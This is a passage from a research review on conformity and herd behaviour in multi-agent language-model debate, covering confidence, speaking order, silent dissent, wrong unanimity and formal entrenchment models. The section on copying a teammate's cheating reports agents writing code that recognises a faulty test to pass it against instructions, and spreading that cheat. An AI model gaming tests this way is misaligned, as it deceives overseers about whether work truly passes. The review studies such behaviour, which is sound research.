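Confident peers seem to have more influence, although few experiments change a peer's confidence and nothing else. In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, each of six peers either said it was unsure or committed to an answer, with the committed peers split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one. The models changed 25.3% of their answers when all six peers were unsure and 34.9% when all six committed. But confidence wasn't the only difference, because the unsure peers gave no answer. In Hu and Qu's experiment, "Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B" overturned 66.8% of correct answers and "Person 1: The answer is B" overturned 57.4%. These messages also differed in name and conversational tone.

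In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and gave a confidence score with each answer. A model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent's score was high, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it responded to the score or to better arguments that came with it. Ko and colleagues told the deceivers to stress their experience and expertise, which misled the deciding agent further in some settings but not in others. Length had a more consistent effect, with the deciding agent's accuracy falling as a single deceiver's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs.

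Agents' stated confidence is often barely related to whether they are correct, so following the more confident peer may not improve answers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, the agents' average stated confidence was 99.45 out of 100 when they were right and 97.20 when they were wrong. An agent therefore learns almost nothing about whether a peer is correct from reading that the peer is "98% sure". *CRAwDAD* reports 577 cases in which the first speaker was wrong with a confidence above 90% and the debate then corrected it.

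The follower's own uncertainty also matters. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models with low initial confidence were more likely to join a majority. Newer models show a similar pattern under pressure from a user. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave in about 16 percentage points more often on business and economics questions when it was uncertain. Both papers estimated confidence from a model's behaviour or probabilities. Stated confidence is again much less useful for predicting conformity. Among GPT-4o agents on contested questions, it averaged 96.70 for those that later conformed and 97.37 for those that never changed.

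An agent is also more likely to switch to a peer's answer if it already finds that answer plausible. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found this by measuring the probability that the agent gave to the peer's answer before hearing it. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the models conformed when the suggested answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far away. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. An agent's private estimate therefore limits how far a majority can move it. This limit is a weak protection among copies of one model, because an agent often finds its peers' mistakes plausible.

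### Who speaks first

In the standard procedure all agents revise at once, but many systems have them speak in turn. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the two arrangements in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* by having GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit. The order had a large effect, although the teams mixed different models, all now outdated, and the questions had no correct answers.

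When pairs of models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict least often, in at most 3.1% of debates, compared with 28% to 41% for Claude and Gemini. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 followed earlier speakers the most. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier speaker in a round who gave a verdict multiplied the odds of a model choosing it by 9.20 for GPT-4.1, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. One such speaker would raise a 20% chance of choosing the verdict to about 70% for GPT-4.1 but barely change it for Claude.

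Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on 66% of the conflicts when neither could see the other's verdict. Agreement rose to nearly 90% when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but fell to 40% in the reverse order, so Claude, if anything, moved away from what it had just read. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved away from what it had read more generally, with an odds ratio of about 0.5. When agents speak in turn, the first speaker may therefore have most of the influence if one model follows and little if another does.

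GPT-4.1 followed its peers unless it had already given its own verdict, in which case it resisted them. Deutsch and Gerard similarly found that people conformed much less after writing down their own judgment. An experiment on copies of single models shows that seeing an earlier answer can be enough to make some models, but not all, resist their peers.

### Silent dissent

When an agent gives in to a majority, it may have changed its view or only what it says. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for evidence inside the models, using questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to work out that the country is Spain to answer "Madrid", but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain.

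The procedure followed Asch's. Each agent first completed a statement alone, and only agents that answered correctly continued. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which was the right answer to a different question. The agent also saw its earlier answer before completing the statement again. Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 8% of the questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. A single peer changed the answers of between 0% and 10% of agents. Using five peers instead of three didn't always increase conformity, and Gemma's rate fell from 25% to 8%.

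Ni and Zou examined an agent's activations, the numbers the model computes in each layer, just before the agent said "Rome". They used the Jacobian lens, which ranks tokens (words or parts of words) by how strongly a layer's activations dispose the model to output them, based on the layer's average effect on the final output. They measured how often "Spain" ranked in the top 100 of more than 100,000 tokens and subtracted the same rate for an unrelated control country. A score of 0 means that "Spain" ranked there no more often than the control, and 1 means that "Spain" always did and the control never did.

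A second version of the test hid the agent's earlier answer and showed the words "answer submitted" in its place. The table gives the results for both versions, with scores only for agents that gave in.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in, earlier answer visible | 8% | 39% | 25% | 90% |
| Gave in, earlier answer hidden | 89% | 73% | 36% | 71% |
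| Score, earlier answer visible | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Score, earlier answer hidden | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Hiding the one line of text that showed Qwen3.5-4B its own answer raised its rate of conformity from 8% to 89%. The other Qwen model and Gemma also conformed more often without that line, though the effect was smaller, while Llama conformed less often. A measured rate of conformity therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model, since this detail alone can turn one of the most resistant models into the most compliant.

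Ni and Zou call an agent a silent dissenter if it states the majority's answer while still internally representing the intermediate fact behind its own answer. They found silent dissenters among the agents of three of the four models in the main test, and among those of all four when the agents' earlier answers were hidden. Agents can therefore agree in a debate while still holding internal information that points to another answer.

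This is not evidence that the agents still believed in Madrid, because a model may work out that the country is Spain just from reading the question and then defer to its peers about the capital. Agents that had never given an answer of their own also represented the intermediate fact when they gave in, with scores between 0.21 and 0.50. On identical questions, the score was lower when an agent gave in than when its peers agreed with it. It was 89% as high in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

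A low score doesn't show sincere agreement either. In another test, a coordinator ordered agents to state a certain answer regardless of what they believed. An agent can follow such an order without working out the country. The agents complied, and the score dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to nearly zero in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

Ni and Zou tested whether the intermediate fact could still affect the answer by artificially strengthening that fact in agents that had given in. In the best setting, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. Strengthening the intermediate fact had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the best setting after seeing the results, so these figures are tentative.

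In free debates among three copies, only Llama produced enough cases to analyse. The 29 agents that had abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one scored 0.20. Ni and Zou also tried replacing each agent's vote with the answer its activations favoured. After one round of exchange, the substituted votes were no more accurate than the ordinary vote for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the agents' stated answers.

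Silent dissent also differs from withholding, in which an agent would give a different answer if asked in private. Ni and Zou measured what an agent represents while it speaks, and an agent whose activations represent Spain might well repeat "Rome" in private.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

Most of these experiments used small open models and questions with short answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied programming, mostly with copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and repeated the main tests with other models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the result needed to pass it.

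When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had only honest work in view. Vaid then tested the effect directly by planting records. Without a planted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat in the record, 96% did. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

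An accepted cheat gives other agents a working method and a sign that cheating is permitted, and Vaid found evidence that both matter. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, with the code unchanged, so most agents copied the cheat even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a cheat was useful for passing regardless of its label.

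The teammate's identity and opinion seemed to matter less. Among agents working alone, seeing a cheat as an anonymous piece of code raised the cheating rate from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the code to a successful teammate made no further difference. When agents could see a full record, all 84 copied a cheat that appeared to be a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. When the cheater recommended the method in the team chat, it had no effect (53 of 84 cheated, compared with 54 without the message).

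When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated to 18 of 84. In a separate comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning if the record showed that the check had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

Agents also carried the behaviour over to a second problem with an empty record, where 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference depended largely on what remained in their context, since 39% cheated when a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes.

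## How fast copies agree, and how often they agree on an error

When an agent adopts a peer's answer, the other agents see more support for that answer in the next round, so a modest tendency to follow can have a large effect on the group. Batra and colleagues measured this effect in teams of three copies of one model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). Most debates lasted three rounds after the initial answers, and debates on a subset of 600 questions lasted twelve. Each debate had a self-reflection control of the same length.

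### How quickly disagreement disappears

After twelve rounds of debate, between 94% and 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% under self-reflection. The first two rows of the table cover these groups, and the last two cover all 600 questions.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous at round twelve, debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
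| Unanimous at round twelve, self-reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| No answer changed after round one, debate | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| No answer changed after round one, self-reflection | 80% | 14% | 67% |

Most answer changes came early. In 70% to 90% of the debates, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange. A long transcript is not evidence that the agents are still deciding. Between rounds six and eleven, the debating agents wrote about eight million tokens, and the results shifted by half a percentage point. Qwen's responses grew by an average of 224 characters over the debate, while they shrank by 69 under self-reflection.

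For Qwen, debate increased agreement most on questions without a correct answer. Compared with self-reflection, it raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy. It made almost no difference on openly harmful requests, where the copies already agreed.

Groups of different models can converge just as quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange and to 99.3% after three. Convergence was slower in a pilot test in *When Order Matters* (2026), with three agents and 50 difficult science questions. Unanimity rose sharply in the first few rounds and mostly levelled off by the fourth.

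Shu's control, however, gave a very different result from Batra and colleagues'. When the judges took a second look without seeing their peers, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6%. That rise was about four fifths of the increase that debate produced on the same programs. One possible reason is that Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from and ran at a temperature of 0. Batra and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which adds new random variation in every round and so keeps isolated copies from converging. The share of a group's agreement that comes from discussion depends on such settings, and measuring it requires a control.

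Discussion can also reduce agreement. *The Cost of Consensus* had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds, then measured the average share of agents that gave the most common answer. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B agents agreed more after debate than after self-reflection (83.5% versus 73.0%), but Ministral-3-8B agents agreed less (42.3% versus 55.2%). The Ministral agents gave up 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' calculations, and apparently switched to different wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, they agreed about as often after debate as after self-reflection. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) also reports that one round of debate raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%.

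### Agreement on a wrong answer

In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate increased wrong unanimity for all three models. After three rounds it was 3.1 percentage points more common than under self-reflection for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. For Llama, this meant that all three copies gave the same wrong answer on 19.2% of questions instead of 11.8%. (An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the reference answer, which for some questions was a moral judgment or an expected behaviour, such as refusing a request.)

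The groups' majority answers were about as accurate after debate as after self-reflection, and for Llama they were more accurate. The additional unanimous wrong answers must therefore have come mainly from groups whose majority would also have been wrong after self-reflection, but in which one copy would have kept a different answer.

Groups that split 2 to 1 at first and were unanimous after three rounds had usually settled on the initial majority's answer. This happened in 76% of such groups with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma. One reason early majorities tend to win is that a lone dissenter reads two messages for the other answer and none for its own. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was nearly the same whether the group ended up right or wrong. With Llama, 64% of the groups that ended up right had followed the initial majority, compared with 80% of those that ended up wrong.

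When the initial vote was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups each ended debate unanimous on that same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under self-reflection. The gap was even wider in twelve-round debates on the questions that had divided the copies. Between 40% and 57% of those debates ended with the copies unanimous on a wrong answer, compared with 9% to 21% under self-reflection, but these figures come from only about 45 groups per model.

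*From Debate to Decision* (2026), by Wang, Xie and colleagues, tested a rule for deciding when a group's answer should go to a human for review. It used larger models, in a mixed team of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The three models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions from MMLU-Pro. After one round of revision, they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 14.2% of these disputed questions. After three rounds, this had risen to 23.9%, or 469 questions.

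The risk of converging on an error varied by subject, from 12.1% of initially disputed questions in mathematics to 33.3% in psychology and 34.8% in law. The models were most accurate in mathematics, where they can also check each other's steps, and least accurate in law. Wang and colleagues did not test the same groups with communication turned off, so some of the 469 groups might have converged on the error anyway.

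### Right answers abandoned

Wynn and colleagues found that, across their debates, agents changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including teams of copies of one model, and had them debate for two rounds. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and they repeated this with five random seeds.

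On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten combinations of models scored lower after debate than in their initial vote. On MMLU, three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, and three copies of Llama fell from 61.6% to 57.8%. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini rose from 81.4% to 82.2%, which is well within the margin of error. On school mathematics, Mistral copies gained 2.8 points and Llama copies lost 3.4.

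Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it. These losses also increased in the second round, so an agent that had resisted its peers once might still give in later. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reliably reduce the losses and in many cases increased them.

These results are consistent with conformity but don't prove it. The experiment had no self-reflection control, so some agents might have abandoned their answers simply because they were asked again. Also, when only one agent has the right answer, the question is probably hard for the model, and that agent may have been unsure from the start.

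In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to follow the process more closely. Each puzzle has four to nine characters who make statements about one another. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents, mostly in mixed teams of three, had to work out each character's role. They discussed one character at a time, so the researchers knew before each discussion which answer had a majority and whether it was right.

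Agents that started in a correct majority were correct after the discussion more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority moved to the correct answer in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates to majority pressure. But an agent in a wrong majority has made the mistake itself, so a weak model may keep its answer because it can't find the error, even if it is willing to disagree with its peers.

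Discussions that overturned a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change. Overall, the teams went from solving 17% of four-character puzzles before the debate to 69% after it, and from 3% to 36% of eight-character puzzles. An agent can check a proposed solution to such a puzzle against every statement, which may make a good argument easier to recognize than on a question about law. But some of the gain may not have come from peers, because the agents reconsidered each character separately and GPT-5, a stronger model, decided any character on which they had no majority.

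### Effective independent voters

When three agents all agree, their agreement can represent anything from one judgment to three separate ones. The number of effective independent voters measures where a group falls in this range, and it depends on how strongly the agents' successes and failures are correlated.

Give each agent a score of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If each of n agents is right with probability p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p). If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average score is

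p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m fully independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the group's:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For three agents, this is 3/(1 + 2ρ). Three agents count as three voters if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.9, they count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07 voters. Adding copies barely helps at that correlation, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, and even a thousand copies would count as only 1.11 voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to work by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965, and *PACE* (2026) applies it to debates with any number of agents.

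Batra and colleagues calculated this number for questions that had initially divided the copies:

| | Debate | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|
| After three rounds | 1.15 to 1.33 | 1.80 to 2.34 |
| After twelve rounds | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.70 to 2.10 |

The twelve-round figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after self-reflection. For example, suppose three agents vote and each is right 70% of the time. They all repeat one agent's answer on nine questions out of ten and answer independently on the tenth, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The majority is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.784, or 70.8%, compared with 78.4% for three independent voters and 70% for one.

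Copies of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so their answers are somewhat correlated even without discussion. Across all questions with a reference answer, including those on which the copies agreed from the start, self-reflecting groups of three were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters after three rounds, and debating groups to 1.07. Debate accounts only for the difference between these figures, not for the full drop from three.

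The measure shows how much the second and third votes add as evidence once the agents have talked, so a low number doesn't mean the group is wrong. If one agent found a proof and convinced the other two on every question, the three would count as a single voter but would be more accurate than before they talked.

### What unanimity is worth as evidence

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each independent assessment adds its own amount to the log-odds that an answer is right, which is the same as multiplying the odds. Suppose a question has two equally plausible answers and each agent is right 70% of the time. One agent's answer then has odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. If three independent agents agree, the odds rise to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the probability that the answer is right rises from 70% to 93%.

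With a correlation of 0.9, the three agents are unanimously right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.343, or 66.4%, and unanimously wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.027, or 27.3%. When they agree, they are right 71% of the time. Their unanimity is therefore hardly better evidence than a single answer, although to an observer it looks the same as agreement among three independent agents.

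In Wang and colleagues' counts, wrong unanimity was more common on questions where the models had first disagreed. Their three models agreed from the start on 2,195 of the 4,158 questions, and 117 of these (5.3%) ended in wrong unanimity. Of the questions on which they first disagreed, 23.9% ended that way. The disputed questions were probably harder, which is why the disagreement was informative. By the last round, the team was unanimous on 4,020 questions, and 14.6% of those unanimous answers were wrong. An observer can't tell from these final answers which questions had been in dispute, but can if the first answers are kept.

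Shu's panel also lost its narrow splits, which had marked less reliable verdicts. On the full set of 600 programs, the seven judges' initial majority was right 65.3% of the time when they split 4 to 3 and 85.5% of the time otherwise. Shu could follow 291 of the programs through all rounds. On these, 10 verdicts were narrow splits before the exchange, 2 after one round and none after two. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Eight of the 24 initial errors were unanimous, as were all 22 errors that remained at the end.

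Shu concludes that dissent had originally flagged two thirds of the errors. That figure overstates the value of dissent, because about 60% of the 291 verdicts had at least one dissenter. The majority was wrong on 9% of the verdicts with dissent and 7% of the unanimous ones, so dissent alone was a weak warning in this sample. But the sample probably understates how useful disagreement is in general, because Shu dropped a program whenever software could not read one judge's reply, and this happened far more often on programs that divided the panel.

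In Shu's experiment, a second look without peers also removed most of the disagreement, so disagreement is most useful as a warning sign when measured in the first answers, before any revision. Later votes can still help choose an answer, but they are much weaker evidence of how far to trust it.

### Larger and newer models

The evidence on copies of one model comes mostly from small or old models. Batra and colleagues used models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Wynn and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. More capable models will disagree on fewer questions of the same difficulty, and some, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments, are less likely to follow their peers. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for a frontier model, with unanimity recorded in every round and compared with self-reflection.

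The closest comparison is *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), in which three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, a much more capable model from OpenAI, judged whether a claim followed from a given text. One copy acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the subject. They answered separately, read one another's arguments and answered again. The second round added little, because most of its arguments closely resembled those in the first.

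Across six sets of claims, errors correlated at 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert. The average of 0.67 makes the three copies equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters. For individual sets, the figure ranges from 1.07 to 1.44. The sceptic's errors differed most from the others' on two sets that required close reading of Wikipedia passages and scientific abstracts, so its instructions produced some independence there.

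Even with a stronger model and three different roles, the group was far closer to one independent voter than to three. Ji didn't run the copies without discussion, so the effect of the debate itself on a model of this class remains unmeasured. Much of the correlation may come from the copies' shared weights and evidence.

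## When an early majority becomes permanent

Once most of the copies in a team agree, further discussion rarely changes the team's answer. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), three copies of one model debated 200 multiple-choice questions. The initial majority was right on 152 questions, and debate changed six of those answers to wrong ones. Debate corrected five of the other 48, so the team's accuracy barely changed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also reports that agents in a correct minority adopted the majority's answer more often than they changed it.

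These counts show that majorities last but don't explain why. Researchers have built mathematical models that reduce each agent to a few rules to explain entrenchment, in which discussion fixes an early answer whether or not it is right. The models differ on whether a minority with the right answer can still win, and therefore on what an operator would have to change to make that possible.

### Treating repetition as evidence

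*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) treats a language model as answering in two steps. The model first infers a latent concept, the idea underlying the text in its context, and then writes a response that expresses it. The paper's main assumption is that once the model has inferred a concept, the question and the peers' messages have no further influence on what it writes. Under this assumption, peers can change an agent's answer only by changing which concept the agent infers.

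By Bayes' rule, the weight an agent gives to a concept θ after reading n responses is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ)

The first two factors represent what the agent would conclude alone, and the rest represent the influence of the responses it reads. Suppose an agent working alone finds concept A nine times as likely as concept B, but each response it reads is twice as probable under B as under A. Three such responses reduce the odds in favour of A from 9:1 to 9:8. A fourth puts B ahead by 16:9, and after ten the odds for B exceed 100:1. This happens even if all the responses make the same point.

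Multiplying in this way is correct only if the messages are independent evidence, and messages from copies of one model are not independent. An agent that treats ten such messages as independent may count the same mistake ten times.

Estornell and Liu derived three theorems from this framework:

- As the number of identical copies grows, the probability that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero. A large set of responses points clearly to one concept, the copies write their next responses from that concept, and those responses point back to it.
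- As the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine what an agent writes next, regardless of the other responses and even of the question.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy of the debate. A misconception here is a wrong concept that seems to the model to explain more than half of the relevant questions better than the right concept does.

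The first two theorems describe what happens as the number of copies or responses approaches infinity, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a team of three or six. In Estornell and Liu's experiments, six copies of GPT-3.5 reached 88% on arithmetic problems after ten rounds, compared with 53% for a single copy. Some of that gain may come from having six votes, but the team was clearly not stuck. On high-school questions from MMLU, the same team gained only one point, from 73% to 74%.

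They also tested the effect of repetition directly by having each of four models read 11 responses, some giving a randomly chosen target answer and the rest a different one. The more responses gave the target answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. This supports the prediction that the number of responses giving an answer matters, but not the explanation, since a model that simply copied the most common answer would behave the same way.

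### Persuasion that follows popularity

A simpler model leaves out concepts and tracks only how common each answer is. In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025) imagine that agents debate in pairs. If both agents hold the same answer, they keep it. If they disagree, the probability that an answer wins equals its share before the debate began. In this model, an argument's persuasiveness depends on how likely the language model was to produce its conclusion before debating, not on whether the argument is sound.

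Let p(t) be the share of agents that hold an answer in round t, and p(0) its initial share. Two agents picked at random both hold the answer with probability p(t)², and exactly one of them holds it with probability 2p(t)(1 − p(t)). The share in the next round is therefore

p(t+1) = p(t)² + 2p(t)(1 − p(t)) × p(0)

From a 60/40 split, one round raises the leading answer's share to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648, or 64.8%. Two more rounds raise it to 69.4% and then 73.6%.

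Subtracting p(t) from both sides shows where this process ends:

p(t+1) − p(t) = p(t)(1 − p(t))(2p(0) − 1)

The right side of the equation is positive when p(0) is above one half and negative when it is below. An answer that starts with just 51% support therefore eventually reaches 100%, and the alternatives disappear. The correct answer can win only if the model already favours it, and in that case debate makes the team more reliable.

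The formula works only for two answers. If three answers start at 40%, 30% and 30%, it gives them 35.2%, 21.6% and 21.6% in the next round, which add up to only 78.4%. Even the most popular answer loses support. A version for several answers would have to compare them in pairs, for example by letting the 40% answer beat a 30% answer with probability 4/7.

Oh and colleagues tested the formula on Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from a pile and may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The best move is known mathematically. They sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model chose each move, ran three rounds of debate, and then estimated the frequencies again. Every move with an initial frequency above 50% became more common, whether it was the best move or a losing one. The formula's predictions differed from the results by −2.5% on average.

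That average may overstate the fit, because predictions that are too high cancel those that are too low. A share near 60% estimated from 20 samples also has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the 13.6-point rise that the formula predicts over three rounds. The consistent direction of the change is stronger evidence than the precise fit. At least for this game, that direction also counts against models that treat debate as a martingale, a process with no average drift.

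### When open dissent can spread

In Oh and colleagues' formula, a right answer has no advantage over an equally popular wrong one. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, allow for such an advantage and then ask when it is strong enough to overturn a majority. Each agent in their model has a private belief and makes a public statement, and both are either right or wrong. Agents see only each other's statements. In every round they follow these rules:

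1. An agent whose belief matches the majority of the statements it sees states its belief. If the majority disagrees with it, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate.
2. An agent that has withheld its belief in this way adopts the majority's answer as its own belief with probability a, the internalization rate.
3. An agent that states its own belief then reconsiders it with probability ρ × d, where d is the share of visible statements that contradict it and ρ is how readily it reconsiders.
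4. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

The hardest case for the team is when nearly everyone is wrong. Suppose a very large group contains only 100 agents that believe the right answer, so each of them sees only wrong statements. On average, 100c of them stay silent about their belief, and 100ca of those lose it. The other 100(1 − c) state their belief. Every statement they see contradicts them, so they reconsider with probability ρ, and 100(1 − c)ρ(1 − r) of them switch to the wrong answer.

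Their statements also reach agents that are wrong. If each agent sees q peers, each right statement reaches about q readers and makes up 1/q of what each of them sees, so it causes ρ reconsiderations on average. A fraction r of these end in the right answer, which adds 100(1 − c)ρr agents to the minority. Subtracting the losses among those that spoke up leaves a net gain from open dissent of 100(1 − c)ρ(2r − 1). Mansuri and colleagues call ρ(2r − 1) the net correction rate, γ. The minority grows if this gain exceeds the loss from silence:

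(1 − c)γ > ca

Solving for c shows that the minority grows only when the withholding rate is below the critical value

c* = γ/(γ + a)

In their example, a is 0.5, ρ is 1 and r is 0.8. This gives γ = 0.6 and c* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the 100 agents lose 20 of their number through silence but gain 36 through open dissent, so the right answer spreads. At a rate of 0.7, they lose 35 and gain only 18, so it dies out. (Agents react to statements from the previous round, which slows the change in both directions but leaves the threshold where it is.)

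Below the threshold, even a small correct minority can eventually persuade the rest of the team. Above it, a wrong consensus persists because agents with the right answer withhold it, then change their minds before they have persuaded anyone. A team above the threshold can still reach the right answer, but only if enough of its agents start with it. A correct consensus is stable at any withholding rate as long as γ is positive, since a unanimous team has no dissent to hide or react to. Conformity in this model therefore mainly prevents teams from recovering after a bad start.

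The formula also implies that encouraging dissent would be useless if reconsidering leads to the right answer no more than half the time. In that case γ is zero or negative, and a wrong majority persists even when every agent speaks openly. If agents never internalize what they say, c* is 1, and silence alone can't make an error permanent because the silent agents keep the right answer and occasionally voice it.

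The derivation assumes that each agent sees at least three peers and follows the majority among them, so it doesn't strictly cover the common team of three, where each agent sees two. If an agent sees only one peer, there is no threshold, because one correct statement is then the entire majority the agent sees.

The assumption that agents follow a majority fits some models better than others. Soffer and colleagues gave agents seven peers and varied how many were allies, meaning peers that gave the correct answer. For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, conformity to the wrong answer was 10.4% with no allies and 11.5% with two. It fell to 2.9% with four allies, which outnumbered the wrong peers. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, it fell from 7.1% with no allies to 6.0% with one, then to 4.3% and 1.3% as more were added. Larger models appear to respond to how many peers are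 on each side, not only to which side has more.

### Testing the threshold on nine models

Mansuri and colleagues tested their theory mainly on a hidden profile, a social psychology task in which a group can identify the best option only by combining facts that members hold separately. Five copies of one model acted as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates, and the stronger candidate was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also had private findings, but these were usually too few to overcome the weaker candidate's apparent lead. Between zero and three agents received enough to identify the stronger candidate on their own, so the initial majority was wrong by design in three quarters of the 120 tasks.

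In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its private findings, but it could not argue for its choice in free text. The agent also gave a private recommendation in response to a separate prompt with the same information. The nine models were GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral, which don't reason before answering, and seven that do, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

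The withholding rate in this experiment counts every case in which an agent publicly stated the majority's answer after its last private answer had opposed it. If the agent also gave the majority's answer in private that round, the case counted as internalization. Only the remaining fraction, c(1 − a), is withholding in the strict sense, where the agent's public and private answers differ. The rate also doesn't distinguish agents that gave in from those that changed their minds because of new evidence.

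The researchers tested agents with the original prompt and with each of two added instructions. The honesty instruction told agents to answer honestly and stated that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. The cohesion instruction told them to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and stated that their evaluation depended partly on team cohesion. Agents followed the majority least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion instruction. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain from discussion (final-vote accuracy minus initial-vote accuracy) shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to c*.

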